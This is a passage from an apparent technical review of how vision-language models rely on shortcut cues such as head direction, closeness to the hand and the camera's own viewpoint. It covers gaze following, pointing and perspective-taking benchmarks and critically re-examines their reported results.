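Zhang and colleagues suggest three ways training data could produce the bias. Pictures with clearly visible eyes may be rare. In pictures that do show a face clearly, the head and eyes may nearly always point the same way, so following the head is enough. Internet data may also contain little of the social feedback from which people learn what a glance means.

These explanations call for different remedies. If training images rarely show the eyes clearly, more close-up photographs of faces should help, even if the head and eyes point the same way in all of them. If the problem is that the head and eyes nearly always point the same way, such photographs would add little, and the model would need examples where they point to different things. The researchers did not count either kind of picture in any VLM's training data, so the hypothesis rests on plausibility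 and one fine-tuning experiment.

Data and architecture are also not entirely separate explanations. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, networks relied too heavily on a cue that was easy to extract, even when another cue was more reliable. The encoder and the size of the picture affect how easily a model can extract the position of an iris, and the training data affect how much it gains by doing so. The bias could occur only when the cue is small and the training data rarely require it.

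### Fine-tuning GazeLLE

To test the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GazeLLE on their own photographs. GazeLLE takes a picture and the position of a person's head and marks the point the person is looking at. It consists of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that stays unchanged during training, and a small trainable part that turns the encoder's output into a map of likely gaze targets. The trainable part has about 2.8 million parameters, according to Ryan and colleagues.

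The researchers pooled the 900 pilot photographs with the 1,360 from the main study and split them at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They ran the training five times with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy on the test photographs, averaged over the five runs.

| Photographs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 63.80% | 85.77% |
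| Natural | 65.22% | 76.81% |
| Congruent | 62.82% | 70.00% |
| Incongruent | 15.65% | 34.15% |

The incongruent score more than doubled, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a rise from below chance to above it. Chance for incongruent photographs is about 30%, or a little higher if scenes with two objects are the most common; the 42% chance level applies only to the pilot set. The fine-tuned model is only about four points above guessing. The percentages fit a test set with 147 incongruent photographs, of which the model got 23 right before training and about 50 after. With so few photographs, a four-point difference could easily be due to which ones happened to be in the test set.

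The model did not guess, so it is also useful to compare it with a model that ignores the eyes. Suppose again that the man's head faces the tulips while his eyes are on the tulips, the bunny or the kettle. A model that ignores the eyes can't tell these three photographs apart, so on average it gets exactly one of the three right, whichever object it favours. If it is right more often on the congruent photograph, it must be right less often on the incongruent ones.

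This gives an expected score for a model that ignores the eyes. The reported percentages fit 78 congruent test photographs. If such a model got 70% of those right, it would miss about 23, and the same number of right answers would fall among the 147 incongruent photographs, for a score of about 16%. The fine-tuned model scored 34% on the incongruent photographs, more than twice as much. For GazeLLE before fine-tuning, the same calculation gives about 20%. It scored slightly less than that, as expected of a model that doesn't use the eyes.

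The gain probably came from GazeLLE learning to use the eyes to some extent. Memorising the training pictures is unlikely to explain it, because those most similar to an incongruent test picture show the same objects and head position but have different right answers. If the encoder stayed frozen, as in the original training setup, its patches must already have carried some usable information about the eyes.

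The experiment does not show whether this skill extends to new people in new rooms, because the random split put photographs of the same three people, in the same rooms and with the same objects, into both the training and the test set. GazeLLE may have learned only what one person's eyes look like when he looks at a certain part of a particular table. Its accuracy on the training photographs reached about 98%, but it still missed two-thirds of the incongruent test photographs, so much of what it learned did not carry over even to new pictures from the same sessions.

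The gap between congruent and incongruent accuracy also remained large, shrinking from 47 points to 36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 1,600 photographs may have been too small. That is plausible, but they did not test whether a larger set would close the gap.

Fine-tuning shows that new data can weaken the bias without a new architecture, but it doesn't establish what caused the bias. The bias may still have arisen because the encoder represents heads more clearly than eyes, with the extra training partly making up for it. A more direct test would train the same model from scratch on two datasets that differ only in how often the head and eyes point in the same direction. It would also have to include a VLM, since GazeLLE has no language model and only locates gaze targets. The researchers present their experiment as a proof of concept and leave open whether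 better data would help other architectures.

### How a model can match people on GazeFollow

GazeLLE's low scores on these photographs seem surprising given its results on GazeFollow, the dataset it was trained on. GazeFollow contains about 122,000 pictures from public image collections, in which human annotators marked where some 130,000 people were looking. Each test picture has about ten annotations. The usual score is the distance between the model's point and the average annotated point, with the picture's width and height each set to 1. Ryan and colleagues report distances of 0.099 for the larger version of GazeLLE and 0.096 for a single human.

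One reason for the difference is that the researchers told the man in the controlled photographs what to look at, whereas GazeFollow's annotators had to infer the target from the picture. Where the eyes were too small to read, the annotators presumably judged by the head and the scene, and a model that does the same will agree with them even if the person was looking elsewhere. Ryan and colleagues raise this difference in labelling to help explain GazeLLE's weakest result on a new dataset. On GOO-Real, where participants in a shop setting were told which objects to look at, the larger GazeLLE's error was 0.175, against about 0.10 on two datasets labelled by human annotators. People in GOO-Real also rarely face the camera, so the difference in labelling may not account for the whole gap.

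Everyday scenes also contain clues that have nothing to do with the face. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following*, found that in its largest errors, GazeLLE often chose an object in someone's hands or the centre of an interaction, sometimes in the opposite direction from the person's gaze. To measure the effect, they had Qwen3-VL-32B draw boxes around things a person in the scene would plausibly attend to, such as a tool in use, a conversation partner or a birthday cake. They called a picture consistent if more than half of the annotated gaze points fell inside the boxes.

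GazeFollow's test set has 3,179 consistent samples and 1,603 inconsistent ones. GazeLLE's average error was 0.083 on the consistent samples and 0.152 on the others, and its error in direction rose from 11 to 21 degrees. Part of this difference may arise because inconspicuous targets are harder to locate, even for a model that reads the face well. Human scores on each group would help separate these effects, but the comparison covers only models. Qwen3-VL could also see which way the person was facing when it drew the boxes, so the boxes may reflect that cue as well as the rest of the scene.

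The man at the table offers no such clues, since any of the objects could be his target. In incongruent photographs, the head is also a misleading cue. The task may also require more precision, since an error of 0.1 is about 45 pixels in a picture 448 pixels wide, which could be enough to move the answer from one object to its neighbour.

Conflict between head and eye direction was a known problem before VLMs were used for gaze following. *Patch-level Gaze Distribution Prediction for Gaze Following* (2022) shows failures on GazeFollow and a video dataset, including some where people's eyes point in a slightly different direction from their heads. Average scores can hide such cases if they are rare.

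Wang, Huang and colleagues also provide evidence that how a model learns from its data matters, as well as the data itself. Further training of GazeLLE's whole encoder on GazeFollow only reduced the error in direction on the inconsistent samples from 21.1 to 20.7 degrees, and it made results slightly worse on a video dataset. They then used the same training pictures with a method that concentrates changes on the patches around the person's head and penalises predictions outside a cone around the true gaze direction. The error fell to 18.0 degrees. This method improves the use of the head region as a whole, but the study does not separate the eyes from the rest of the head.

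### VL4Gaze and EyeVLM

Two larger projects have fine-tuned VLMs themselves. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) turned GazeFollow into 489,000 question-answer pairs about 124,000 images, using Qwen3-VL-32B to describe the people and what they were looking at. The questions cover four tasks: describing what a person is looking at, naming the direction of their gaze (one of eight), giving the target's coordinates, and recognising when a question doesn't identify exactly one person.

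Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the eight directions from 33% to 86%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Its average error in direction fell from 58 to 9 degrees, and its distance from the target fell from 0.281 to 0.067. On a sample of 1,000 test items, the fine-tuned model named the right direction 85% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for GPT-5, neither of which had this training. Its object descriptions improved much less, from 0.564 to 0.637, as scored by Qwen3-VL-32B, which had also written the reference descriptions.

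Some of the questions contain hints about their answers. In one example, the question is which direction a woman "holding a phone" is looking, and the answer is down. A model could guess this from the words alone. Testing models on the questions without the pictures would show how much such hints contribute to the scores.

Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues published EyeVLM in May 2026. It covers two kinds of task. In gaze following, the model marks the point a person is looking at and judges whether that point lies inside the picture. In social gaze prediction, it judges whether two people are looking at each other, whether one is looking at the other's head, or whether both are looking at the same thing. EyeVLM also compares VLMs with specialised gaze models, and the table shows the results on GazeFollow.

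| | Average distance | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| MTGS-DINO-static (specialised) | 0.094 | 11.0° |
| One human | 0.096 | 11.0° |
| GazeLLE, larger version (specialised) | 0.098 | 11.6° |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.110 | 14.5° |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no fine-tuning | 0.184 | 25.3° |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no fine-tuning | 0.215 | 30.7° |

Fine-tuning removed most of the gap on GazeFollow. More of the gap remained on VideoAttentionTarget, a set of video frames, where the fine-tuned model's distance was 0.133, compared with 0.097 for MTGS and 0.051 for a human. Among models without fine-tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. On the first 1,000 GazeFollow test items, its distance was 0.131 and its direction error was 16.4 degrees, compared with 0.164 and 22.4 degrees for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Stronger commercial models are thus clearly better on everyday pictures, although the preliminary round of the controlled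 gaze test gave no evidence of this.

The weak results without fine-tuning do not seem to come from trouble with writing coordinates. Qwen3-VL-8B did no better when Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues divided the picture into a grid and asked it to choose a cell. With 16 cells, it chose the right one 12% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

VLMs appear closer to the specialised models on social gaze, but a model can inflate its score by mostly answering "yes". The measure is F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Half of the test items are true cases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.667. On VideoAttentionTarget, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.699 without fine-tuning when asked whether one person was looking at another's head. It still scored 0.660 when given only the head positions and no picture,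 because it answered "yes" 90% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the score with pictures to 0.829, close to MTGS at 0.832, and a habit of answering "yes" cannot explain an improvement that large.

### Whether better scores mean better use of the eyes

Neither VL4Gaze nor EyeVLM's benchmark distinguishes a model that follows the eyes from one that follows the head. Both define the correct direction as that of a line from the person to the annotated target. Neither groups its pictures by whether the head and eyes point the same way, and the everyday pictures in both probably contain few clear conflicts.

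EyeVLM's training makes it less likely that the eyes contributed much. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues limited each picture to about 200,000 pixels, equivalent to 448 by 448. At 32 by 32 pixels per token, that is about 196 tokens, and an entire head in a group scene may fit into one or two of them. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so training could only improve how the language model used the information the encoder already supplied. That information may well have included head direction, which GPT-5.2 also read poorly in the congruent photographs. A VLM could therefore improve a great deal on GazeFollow just by learning to follow the head more accurately.

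In *It's Written All Over Your Face* (2016), a model estimated gaze direction from photographs of faces with both eyes covered by grey boxes. Its error was larger than with the full face, so the eyes contributed. But it still did better than methods that used only the angle of the head, so other parts of the face also carry information about gaze. A VLM that beats a head-direction baseline may therefore not have used the eyes. Covering the eyes in the benchmark pictures and measuring how far accuracy falls would be more informative than comparing the VLM with that baseline.

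Researchers could also keep the eyes the same and change the head, but they would need human answers for comparison, because some influence of the head is normal. *Measuring and modeling the perception of natural and unconstrained gaze in humans* (2016) demonstrates this influence with the Wollaston illusion. A face appears to look left, but when the same eyes are placed in a head with a different pose, people see the gaze as pointing straight ahead, and computer models give the same result.

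The simplest check would be to run the fine-tuned Qwen models on the controlled photographs, which Zhang and colleagues have made public. If fine-tuning on GazeFollow only taught the models to follow the head better, their accuracy should rise on congruent photographs and fall on incongruent ones. If it taught them to use the eyes, accuracy should rise on both.

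## Mistaking the object near the hand for the one pointed at

A pointing finger, like a glance, indicates a direction that a viewer has to follow to find the object. But a hand usually takes up far more of a picture than an iris does, so lost detail is less likely to explain a VLM's errors with pointing than its errors with gaze.

Suppose a woman wearing smart glasses with a camera points at a jar on a far shelf in her kitchen and asks, "What is this?" A mug is beside her hand, and a bright red kettle is in the middle of the picture. The object she means is the hidden property, and the direction of her finger is the diagnostic cue. A model that answers "a mug" may be using closeness to the hand as a proxy, while one that answers "a kettle" may be using visual prominence (often called saliency) or central position. All three proxies are reasonable guides, since people often point at things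 that are close, easy to notice and straight ahead of them.

### From the finger to the object

In the simplest account, the finger defines a ray:

r(t) = f + t · u, with t ≥ 0

Here f is the position of the fingertip, u is the direction from the base of the finger to its tip, and t is the distance along the ray. The target is the first object the ray meets.

Small errors in u matter more when the target is farther away. An error of 5 degrees moves the ray by less than 3 cm at a distance of 30 cm, but by about 26 cm at 3 metres, which is enough to land on a different jar. A picture also hides depth, so the mug and the jar may both lie on the line of the finger even though the ray passes well above the mug in the room.

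People don't always point along the finger, however. *AD-DINO* (2024) cites research suggesting that they line up the eye, the fingertip and the object, and adds that at close range neither this line nor the line of the arm works well. *CAPE* (Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) found that the target often lies on the line from head to fingertip but sometimes fits the line from wrist to fingertip better. *MIGU* (2026) describes robot systems that use a cone instead of a ray. Human observers don't simply extend a line either. According to *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space*, when people see a pointing arm from the side on a screen, their guesses are biased towards the pointer's shoulder height.

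The choice of line matters for egocentric pictures, which show the scene from the pointer's own position. If the woman lines up her eye, her fingertip and the jar, a camera next to her eye will show the jar close to her fingertip, even though the jar is 3 metres away. In such a picture, closeness to the fingertip is evidence about the target, just as head direction is evidence about gaze.

### EgoPoint-Bench

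In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (April 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues introduced EgoPoint-Bench, a set of questions about first-person pictures of pointing. They call answers "referential hallucination" when they rely on an object's closeness to the hand or its prominence instead of the direction of the finger. The model typically picks the wrong real object in these cases, whereas "hallucination" more often means describing something that isn't there.

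The benchmark has 10,567 simulated items set in 1,838 three-dimensional scenes. For each picture, the software chooses a target and places a virtual person nearby, by default within 3 metres. It turns the camera to face the target, puts one of 42 hand models in the lower part of the view, and rotates the hand until the index finger points at the target. It also makes small random changes to the camera angle so that the pictures are less uniform. It then casts a ray from the fingertip towards the target and discards the picture if the ray hits something else first. The correct target is therefore known without human labelling.

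For the 1,162 real items, eight volunteers wore smart glasses in places such as shops, flats, streets and zoos. When something interested them, they pointed at it, named it and asked a question about it. Software selected sharp frames, and annotators consulted the volunteer when drawing a box around the target. These labels record what the volunteer meant, which may differ from where a line extended from the finger would land.

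The questions cover five capabilities:

- basic perception, such as the object's category or colour
- function and state, such as whether it is edible
- spatial context, such as where it is
- reading text on the object
- adversarial resilience, which means coping with false premises, such as a question about a part the object doesn't have

They also use three levels of referring language. The most explicit mentions the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), the next gives a rough location ("that thing over there"), and the last is a bare pronoun ("this"). Some questions are multiple choice or true/false, and others are open-ended, with GPT-4o grading the answers. Scores in the table are percentages.

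| | Simulated | Real | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2 | 71.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 72.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8 | 66.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 81.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| Random choice | 31.1 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

The human scores come from three volunteers who answered 1,000 of the questions. The figures for random choice leave out the open-ended questions, so they are only a rough baseline for the models.

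Mentioning the gesture did not reliably help. On simulated items, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% when the question referred to pointing and 60% when it used a bare pronoun. On real items, it scored 73% in both cases. The questions differ between levels, so some may be harder, but these results give no sign that the models fail because they don't link "this" to the gesture.

A model that scores about 60% overall may find the target either more or less often than that. It may find the jar but misread the label, or it may pick the wrong item and still answer correctly that "this" is edible because everything on the shelf is. To find out how often a model chooses the object nearest the hand, we need to look at its wrong answers.

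### Sorting the errors afterwards

Li, Gao and colleagues manually sorted 400 errors by Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, half from simulated pictures and half from real ones. In "proximal distraction", the model chose something right next to the finger. In "gesture neglect", it ignored the gesture and chose a prominent or distant object. In "reasoning failure", it found the target but answered the question wrongly. The first two kinds were the most common.

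This shows that the models often identified the wrong object, but it is weaker evidence about why. The first two categories cover almost any wrong object, since an object is either next to the finger or somewhere else. The target may also appear close to the fingertip. A model that followed the finger but slightly misjudged its direction would then often choose a neighbour of the target, and this error would count as proximal distraction. Showing that the models prefer objects near the finger would require knowing how often a model without that preference would choose one.

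One of their examples comes closer to an incongruent item. A user points at a white jacket, but perspective makes the finger appear closer to a brown one in the picture. Gemini 3 Pro and the original Qwen3-VL-8B both got the question wrong, while the fine-tuned Qwen model got it right. A large set of such pictures, matched with congruent ones, could establish that models use the shortcut. The benchmark has no such set, because Li, Gao and colleagues did not vary closeness or prominence, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the spacing between objects in the gaze experiment.

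EgoPoint-Bench is therefore good evidence that the tested models often fail to find the target, but only suggestive evidence that they use closeness or prominence as a shortcut. Its simulator could provide a stronger test by keeping the room, camera and hand position fixed, rotating the finger from one object to another, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

### What simulated training taught the model

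Li, Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned several open models on simulated items only. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 58.3% to 81.4% on simulated test items and from 58.1% to 72.0% on real ones. The gain on real pictures shows that some of what it learned carries over to new people and places. But that gain is about 9 points smaller than the one on simulated items, so part of the improvement appears to be specific to the simulation.

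The researchers' explanation is that real pointing and real backgrounds are more varied. The geometry may also differ, because the simulated finger points straight at the target, whereas a person who lines up the eye and the fingertip may hold the finger at another angle. A model that had learned to extend the line of the simulated finger would then sometimes make mistakes on real pictures. Familiar rooms may also raise the simulated score. Each combination of scene and object occurs only once, but there are nearly six items per scene on average, so a test picture may show a room that also appeared in training.

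The position of the target is a more serious problem. Because the simulated camera turns to face it, the target is near the middle of almost every training picture. A model could therefore improve by learning to choose the central object without following the finger. This rule would also help on real pictures if people tend to face what they point at, so the fine-tuning results don't show whether a model learned the rule or became better at reading the gesture. However, a strong preference for the centre would have given the original models high scores on the simulated items, and their scores were not high. Such a preference is therefore unlikely to explain most of their errors there.

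The results by question type also show that not all of the improvement came from understanding pointing better. On real items, the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B gained 35 points on adversarial questions, 13 on basic perception and 3 on reading text. A model can improve on adversarial questions by learning to expect false premises, without getting better at finding the target. The older LLaVA-1.5-7B is a clearer example, gaining 26 points on real adversarial questions and only 1 on basic perception. Qwen3-VL-8B's 13-point gain on basic perception is better evidence that it found the right object more often, although it could have done so by choosing the central one.

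### Pointing in video

*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a similar benchmark, EgoPointVQA, for short egocentric videos. It has 4,000 synthetic videos and 400 real ones, which 20 participants recorded with smart glasses while pointing at objects around them. The test uses 300 of the real videos and 672 multiple-choice questions. The synthetic videos and the other 100 real ones are for training.

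The "reference" questions, which ask what the pointed-at object is, are the most relevant here. People answered 98% of them correctly, GPT-5 76%, the open model InternVL3-8B 66% and GPT-4o 56%. Guessing would give 20%. Other questions ask about things like colour, position, the number of similar objects, or the order in which the person pointed at several objects.

Choi and colleagues name two dominant kinds of error, confusion about the order of several gestures and a bias towards prominent or central objects, as when a model picks a nearby blue shirt instead of the object the person is pointing at. They give examples but did not report how often each error occurs or vary the objects' prominence or position. Their examples are therefore even weaker evidence of a shortcut than the 400 sorted errors, although they suggest what a controlled test should look for.

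The proposed remedy, Hand Intent Tokens (HINT), gives the model the shape and position of the hand directly. A separate program estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand in each video frame. A small network turns the resulting 63 numbers into one token, which goes into the model's input next to the image tokens for that frame. If the program's confidence score for the detected hand is too low, no token is added. HINT does not calculate where the pointing ray lands, so the model still has to learn how the hand's geometry relates to the objects in the picture.

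Fine-tuning alone raised InternVL3-8B's score on reference questions from 66.1% to 68.5%, and fine-tuning with HINT raised it to 75.0%. Its average over all six kinds of question rose from 58.0% with no training to 63.7% with HINT. The larger InternVL3-14B's average rose from 62.7% to 68.1%, slightly above the 67.5% that Qwen3-VL-32B achieved without such training.

The benefit on reference questions is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Most of the reported percentages fit a set of 168 questions, so the 6.5-point gap between fine-tuning alone and HINT is about 11 questions. HINT's score also depends on how confident the program must be before it adds a token. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the score from 75.0% to 64.9%, which is below fine-tuning alone. Drawing an arrow from the fingertip on the video frames gave 70.2%. If the model's only problem were reading the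 finger's direction, the arrow should have helped more, unless the arrows were often inaccurate.

Choi and colleagues also removed the hand from the videos, leaving the rest of the scene and the camera movement unchanged. The HINT model's score on reference questions fell from 75.0% to 41.7%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the hand, but it does not show that the model follows where the finger points, because a model that always chose the object nearest the hand would also do worse without it.

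The remaining 41.7% is about twice chance. It can't come from the wording, because a model given the questions without the videos scored only 16.7%. The scene must therefore contain other clues to the target, and prominence and central position are plausible ones. Choi and colleagues note that targets tend to be near the centre of the frame, although their positions vary widely. Any model could use these clues, but the experiment does not show how much the original models relied on them when the hand was visible.

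### Making the ray explicit

A third dataset shows how hard it is to tell from ordinary test scores whether a model followed the pointing gesture or chose a prominent object. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Ground, a set of 15,338 real and synthetic egocentric images, and asks models to draw a box around the target. Without a description of the target or the location of the hand, Qwen3-VL-8B found the target 56% of the time. Giving it the hand's location raised this to 60%, and giving it a vague description such as "that boy" raised it to 65%. People reached 92% with the hand's location.

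Giving the model the hand's location may help only a little because the model ignores the gesture and picks something prominent, or because it has already found the hand, which is visible in the picture either way. People make up 47% of the targets, so a preference for people would often lead to the right answer.

Two related projects make the model work out the finger's direction before it chooses an object. *PointVG-R* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to locate the hand, mark the base and tip of the finger, draw a ray and then box the target. The overlap between its boxes and the correct ones was 15.9 points higher than the baseline's. *VistaRef* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a similar calculation to a model built for locating objects and gained about 14 points over the same kind of model without it. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the original problem as drift, in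 which the model's choice moves away from the target when objects are distant or close together.

An imprecise reading of the finger could cause this kind of drift even without a bias toward objects near the hand. Both projects, like EyeVLM, kept the image encoder frozen during training, so the gains came from better use of the information it already supplied.

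## Reporting the camera's view as another's view

A viewer can find what a person is looking at or pointing at by following a line from the person's eyes or finger to an object. Working out what that person sees can take more than this, because the object may look different from where they are. The hidden property is then how the object looks to that person, and the proxy cue is the image itself. A response is egocentric if it reports the camera's view when the question is about another agent's view.

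### Two levels of perspective taking

Suppose a woman sits across a table from the camera. A sheet of paper lies flat between them, and the digit on it looks like a 6 from the camera's side. Level-1 perspective taking means judging whether she can see the digit or whether something, such as a cereal box, blocks her view. Level-2 perspective taking means judging what the digit looks like to her, in this case a 9.

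*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the distinction also covers questions about position. Whether a cup is in front of the woman or behind her is a Level-1 question, because her line of sight is enough to answer it. Whether it is on her left or her right is a Level-2 question, because her left is the camera's right when she faces the camera. People make Level-1 judgements quickly, but Level-2 judgements take longer the further the other person's viewpoint is turned from their own. Children also master Level-2 judgements later.

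If the woman moves to the camera's side of the table, both views show a 6. The item is then congruent, so a right answer doesn't show whose view the model reported.

### One item from FlipSet

In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, introduced FlipSet, a Level-2 test that uses short strings of digits and letters. In one item, a white card reads "81" and a toy monkey sits on the opposite side of it. The question is "What does the monkey see on the card?", and each of the four options stands for a different way of answering:

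- "18" is the intended answer, which is what "81" becomes after a turn of 180 degrees.
- "81" is the egocentric response, the string as the camera shows it.
- "78" looks similar to "18", so it suggests that the model tried to work out the monkey's view and got a character wrong.
- "87" is supposed to have no relation to either view, so it suggests guessing.

The last two labels are less certain than the others. "87" differs from "81" only in the final digit, and a 7 resembles a 1, so a model that misread the card while copying it would also answer "87".

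The card's position is a bigger problem. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the card as standing upright on the floor, with the camera facing its front and the monkey facing its back. If the card is opaque, the monkey sees a blank back, which is not among the options. If it is see-through, the monkey sees a mirror image, with the characters upright but in reverse order and flipped from left to right. The intended answer, the string turned by 180 degrees, is correct only if the card lies flat between the two viewers, like the sheet of paper on the table.

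Whether the string is rotated or mirrored makes no difference for "81", which reads "18" either way (apart from the small flag on the 1), but it does for most of the test. Only 2 of FlipSet's 28 strings belong to the class that "81" illustrates, and the examples for the other classes all contain a 6, a 9 or letters that look different when rotated than when mirrored. A "q", for instance, becomes a "b" when rotated and a "p" when mirrored. In one example, the model DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat reasoned that a "q" seen from the opposite side looks like a "p". Wang, Li and colleagues counted this as an error, although a see-through card would show a "p".

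FlipSet's accuracy score therefore measures how often a model picks the rotated string, which is not always what the monkey would see. The count of egocentric responses is more reliable, because the monkey would not see the original string under any of these readings. But the flaw may inflate that count too. For the string "nod", the options are "pou", "uop", "don" and "nod". None of them is the mirror image, so a model that looks for it may choose the original string instead. A model could also take the question to be about what is written on the card, which doesn't depend on where the viewer is.

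### What 103 models answered

The researchers showed each of the 28 strings with 12 arrangements of the options, for 336 trials per model. They tested 103 publicly available VLMs with 1 to 90 billion parameters. Mean accuracy was 8.96%, against a chance level of 25%, and 91.3% of the models scored below chance. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 33.9%. A model would score about the same by ruling out the string in the picture and guessing among the other three options. This works because every item in FlipSet is incongruent.

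The paper describes the figure of 75.88% for egocentric responses in two ways, as a share of errors and as a share of all answers. The second must be right:

| Response | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 8.96% |
| Egocentric | 75.88% |
| Similar-looking string | 8.29% |
| Unrelated string | 5.30% |
| Invalid reply | 1.57% |

Errors make up 91.04% of the answers, and about 83% of those errors are egocentric. If the models had no preference among the three wrong options, about a third of the errors would be egocentric.

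The order of the options accounts for little of this. The correct answer appears equally often in each position, but the egocentric one comes first in 6 of the 12 arrangements and never comes last, although the researchers say the design is balanced. A model that always chose the first option would give the correct answer in 25% of trials and the egocentric one in 50%. Two models, Falcon and OmniLMM, have exactly these scores, so they may not have used the picture at all. The average model gave the correct answer in far fewer than 25% of trials and the egocentric one in far more than 50%, so the string in the picture must have led it to the egocentric answer.

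### Copying without another viewpoint

To find out why models choose that string, Wang, Li and colleagues asked 24 of them two more questions about the same pictures. One was a yes-or-no question about whether the monkey sees a different string from the one in the image. The other, which did not mention the monkey, was what the string would be if rotated by 180 degrees, with the same four options as before. On average, the models answered 90.4% of the yes-or-no questions and 26.1% of the rotation questions correctly. They scored 10.3% on the original question, which the researchers regard as a combination of the two.

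The 90.4% is weak evidence that models can detect when the views differ, because the right answer is "yes" for every string. Thirteen of the models scored 100%, but a model that always outputs "yes" would get the same score. Adding strings such as "88", which look the same after a half turn, would have made "no" the right answer in some trials.

The 26.1% is close to guessing, but individual models' scores ranged from 6% to 54%. Seven models scored below 13%, about half of what guessing would give or less. They must have favored a particular wrong answer, most likely the string in the picture, which was again one of the options. If so, these models copy the string even when nobody else's viewpoint is involved. They may tend to report whatever text they can read, in which case "egocentric" would correctly describe their answers but not explain them.

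### Testing the compositional deficit

Wang, Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that the models have a "compositional deficit", meaning that they possess both component abilities but can't combine them. Their evidence is a product rule:

expected score on the combined task = score on whether the views differ × score on rotation

The expected score for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is 1.000 × 0.505 = 0.505, but the model scored only 0.339. Of the 24 models, 22 scored lower than expected, and the median shortfall was 52.3% of the expected score.

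The rule assumes that the combined task requires only the two abilities, and that success on one is independent of success on the other. Without independence, if the two success rates are a and b, the rate at which both succeed can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a is 1, so both ends of the range are 0.505 and independence doesn't matter.

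Guessing matters more. The rule treats every correct answer as a sign of ability, but with four options a model also gets some answers right by luck. If it can rotate a share k of the strings and guesses evenly on the rest, its score is

p = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (p − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 0.505 then corresponds to a k of 0.34. If the model chooses the string in the picture, instead of guessing, whenever it can't work out the rotation, its expected score on the combined task is 0.34. That is almost exactly what it scored, so the deficit disappears. The table applies the same correction to three other models.

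| | Views differ | Rotation | Product | Product, corrected for guessing | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100% | 34.7% | 34.7% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 100% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.1% | 53.5% | 46.1% | 32.7% | 7.4% |

The correction assumes that models copy the camera's view when they are stuck on the combined task. That seems more likely than guessing, because so many answers on that task are egocentric. If models guessed there too, the original product would be the right comparison.

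In the researchers' per-model scores, 11 models scored above chance on rotation, and 9 of those did not score above chance on the combined task. The researchers give the second figure as 16. Of the 11 models, only InternVL2.5-26B and Gemma 3 27B fall more than two points below the corrected product. The other 13 models had no demonstrated ability to rotate the strings that they could have combined with another skill.

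Gemma 3 27B provides the strongest evidence of a real deficit. It chose the rotated string in more than half of the trials when asked to rotate, but in only 7% when asked what the monkey sees. This gap has another explanation, though. The rotation question states which transformation to apply, while the monkey question leaves the model to work it out, and a half turn is the wrong transformation if the card is upright.

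### Asking about the other view first

A more direct way to test whether a model has information it fails to use is to ask for that information just before the model needs it. Researchers have done this with the Director Task, which psychologists first used with people. A "director" stands on the far side of a set of shelves, some of which have backs that block his view. When he asks for the smallest block and the smallest one is hidden from him, he must mean the smallest he can see. Judging what he can see is only a Level 1 task, but the model has to apply that judgement without a reminder.

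In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), nine recent models moved the block hidden from the director in 77.8% of trials and the correct block in 12.0%. Asking the models first which blocks the director could see raised the share of correct moves to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct out of 12, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 right without the extra question.

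When a model reports the director's view correctly and then moves the wrong block, the usual interpretation, according to *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026), is that the model can work out that view but doesn't use it to choose a block. This fits GPT-5.5 better than a lack of ability does. But asking what the director sees may also change how a model understands the request. Without that question, "the smallest block" can mean the smallest one on the shelves, regardless of who can see it.

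### Angles between zero and 180 degrees

FlipSet uses only half turns, for which a model could learn a simple rule, such as turning every 6 into a 9 and reversing the order. Prunty and colleagues tested other angles with pictures of a room seen from above, in which a person stands near a symbol on the floor. Because the symbol lies flat, rotating it gives the person's view. They turned the person through a full circle and added an arrow to show the line of sight, because models had trouble telling which way the person was facing. The table shows how often two of the models named the symbol as the person would see it.

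| Angle between the two views | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 82% | 45% |
| 45–90° | 51% | 28% |
| 90–135° | 21% | 32% |
| 135–180° | 7% | 57% |

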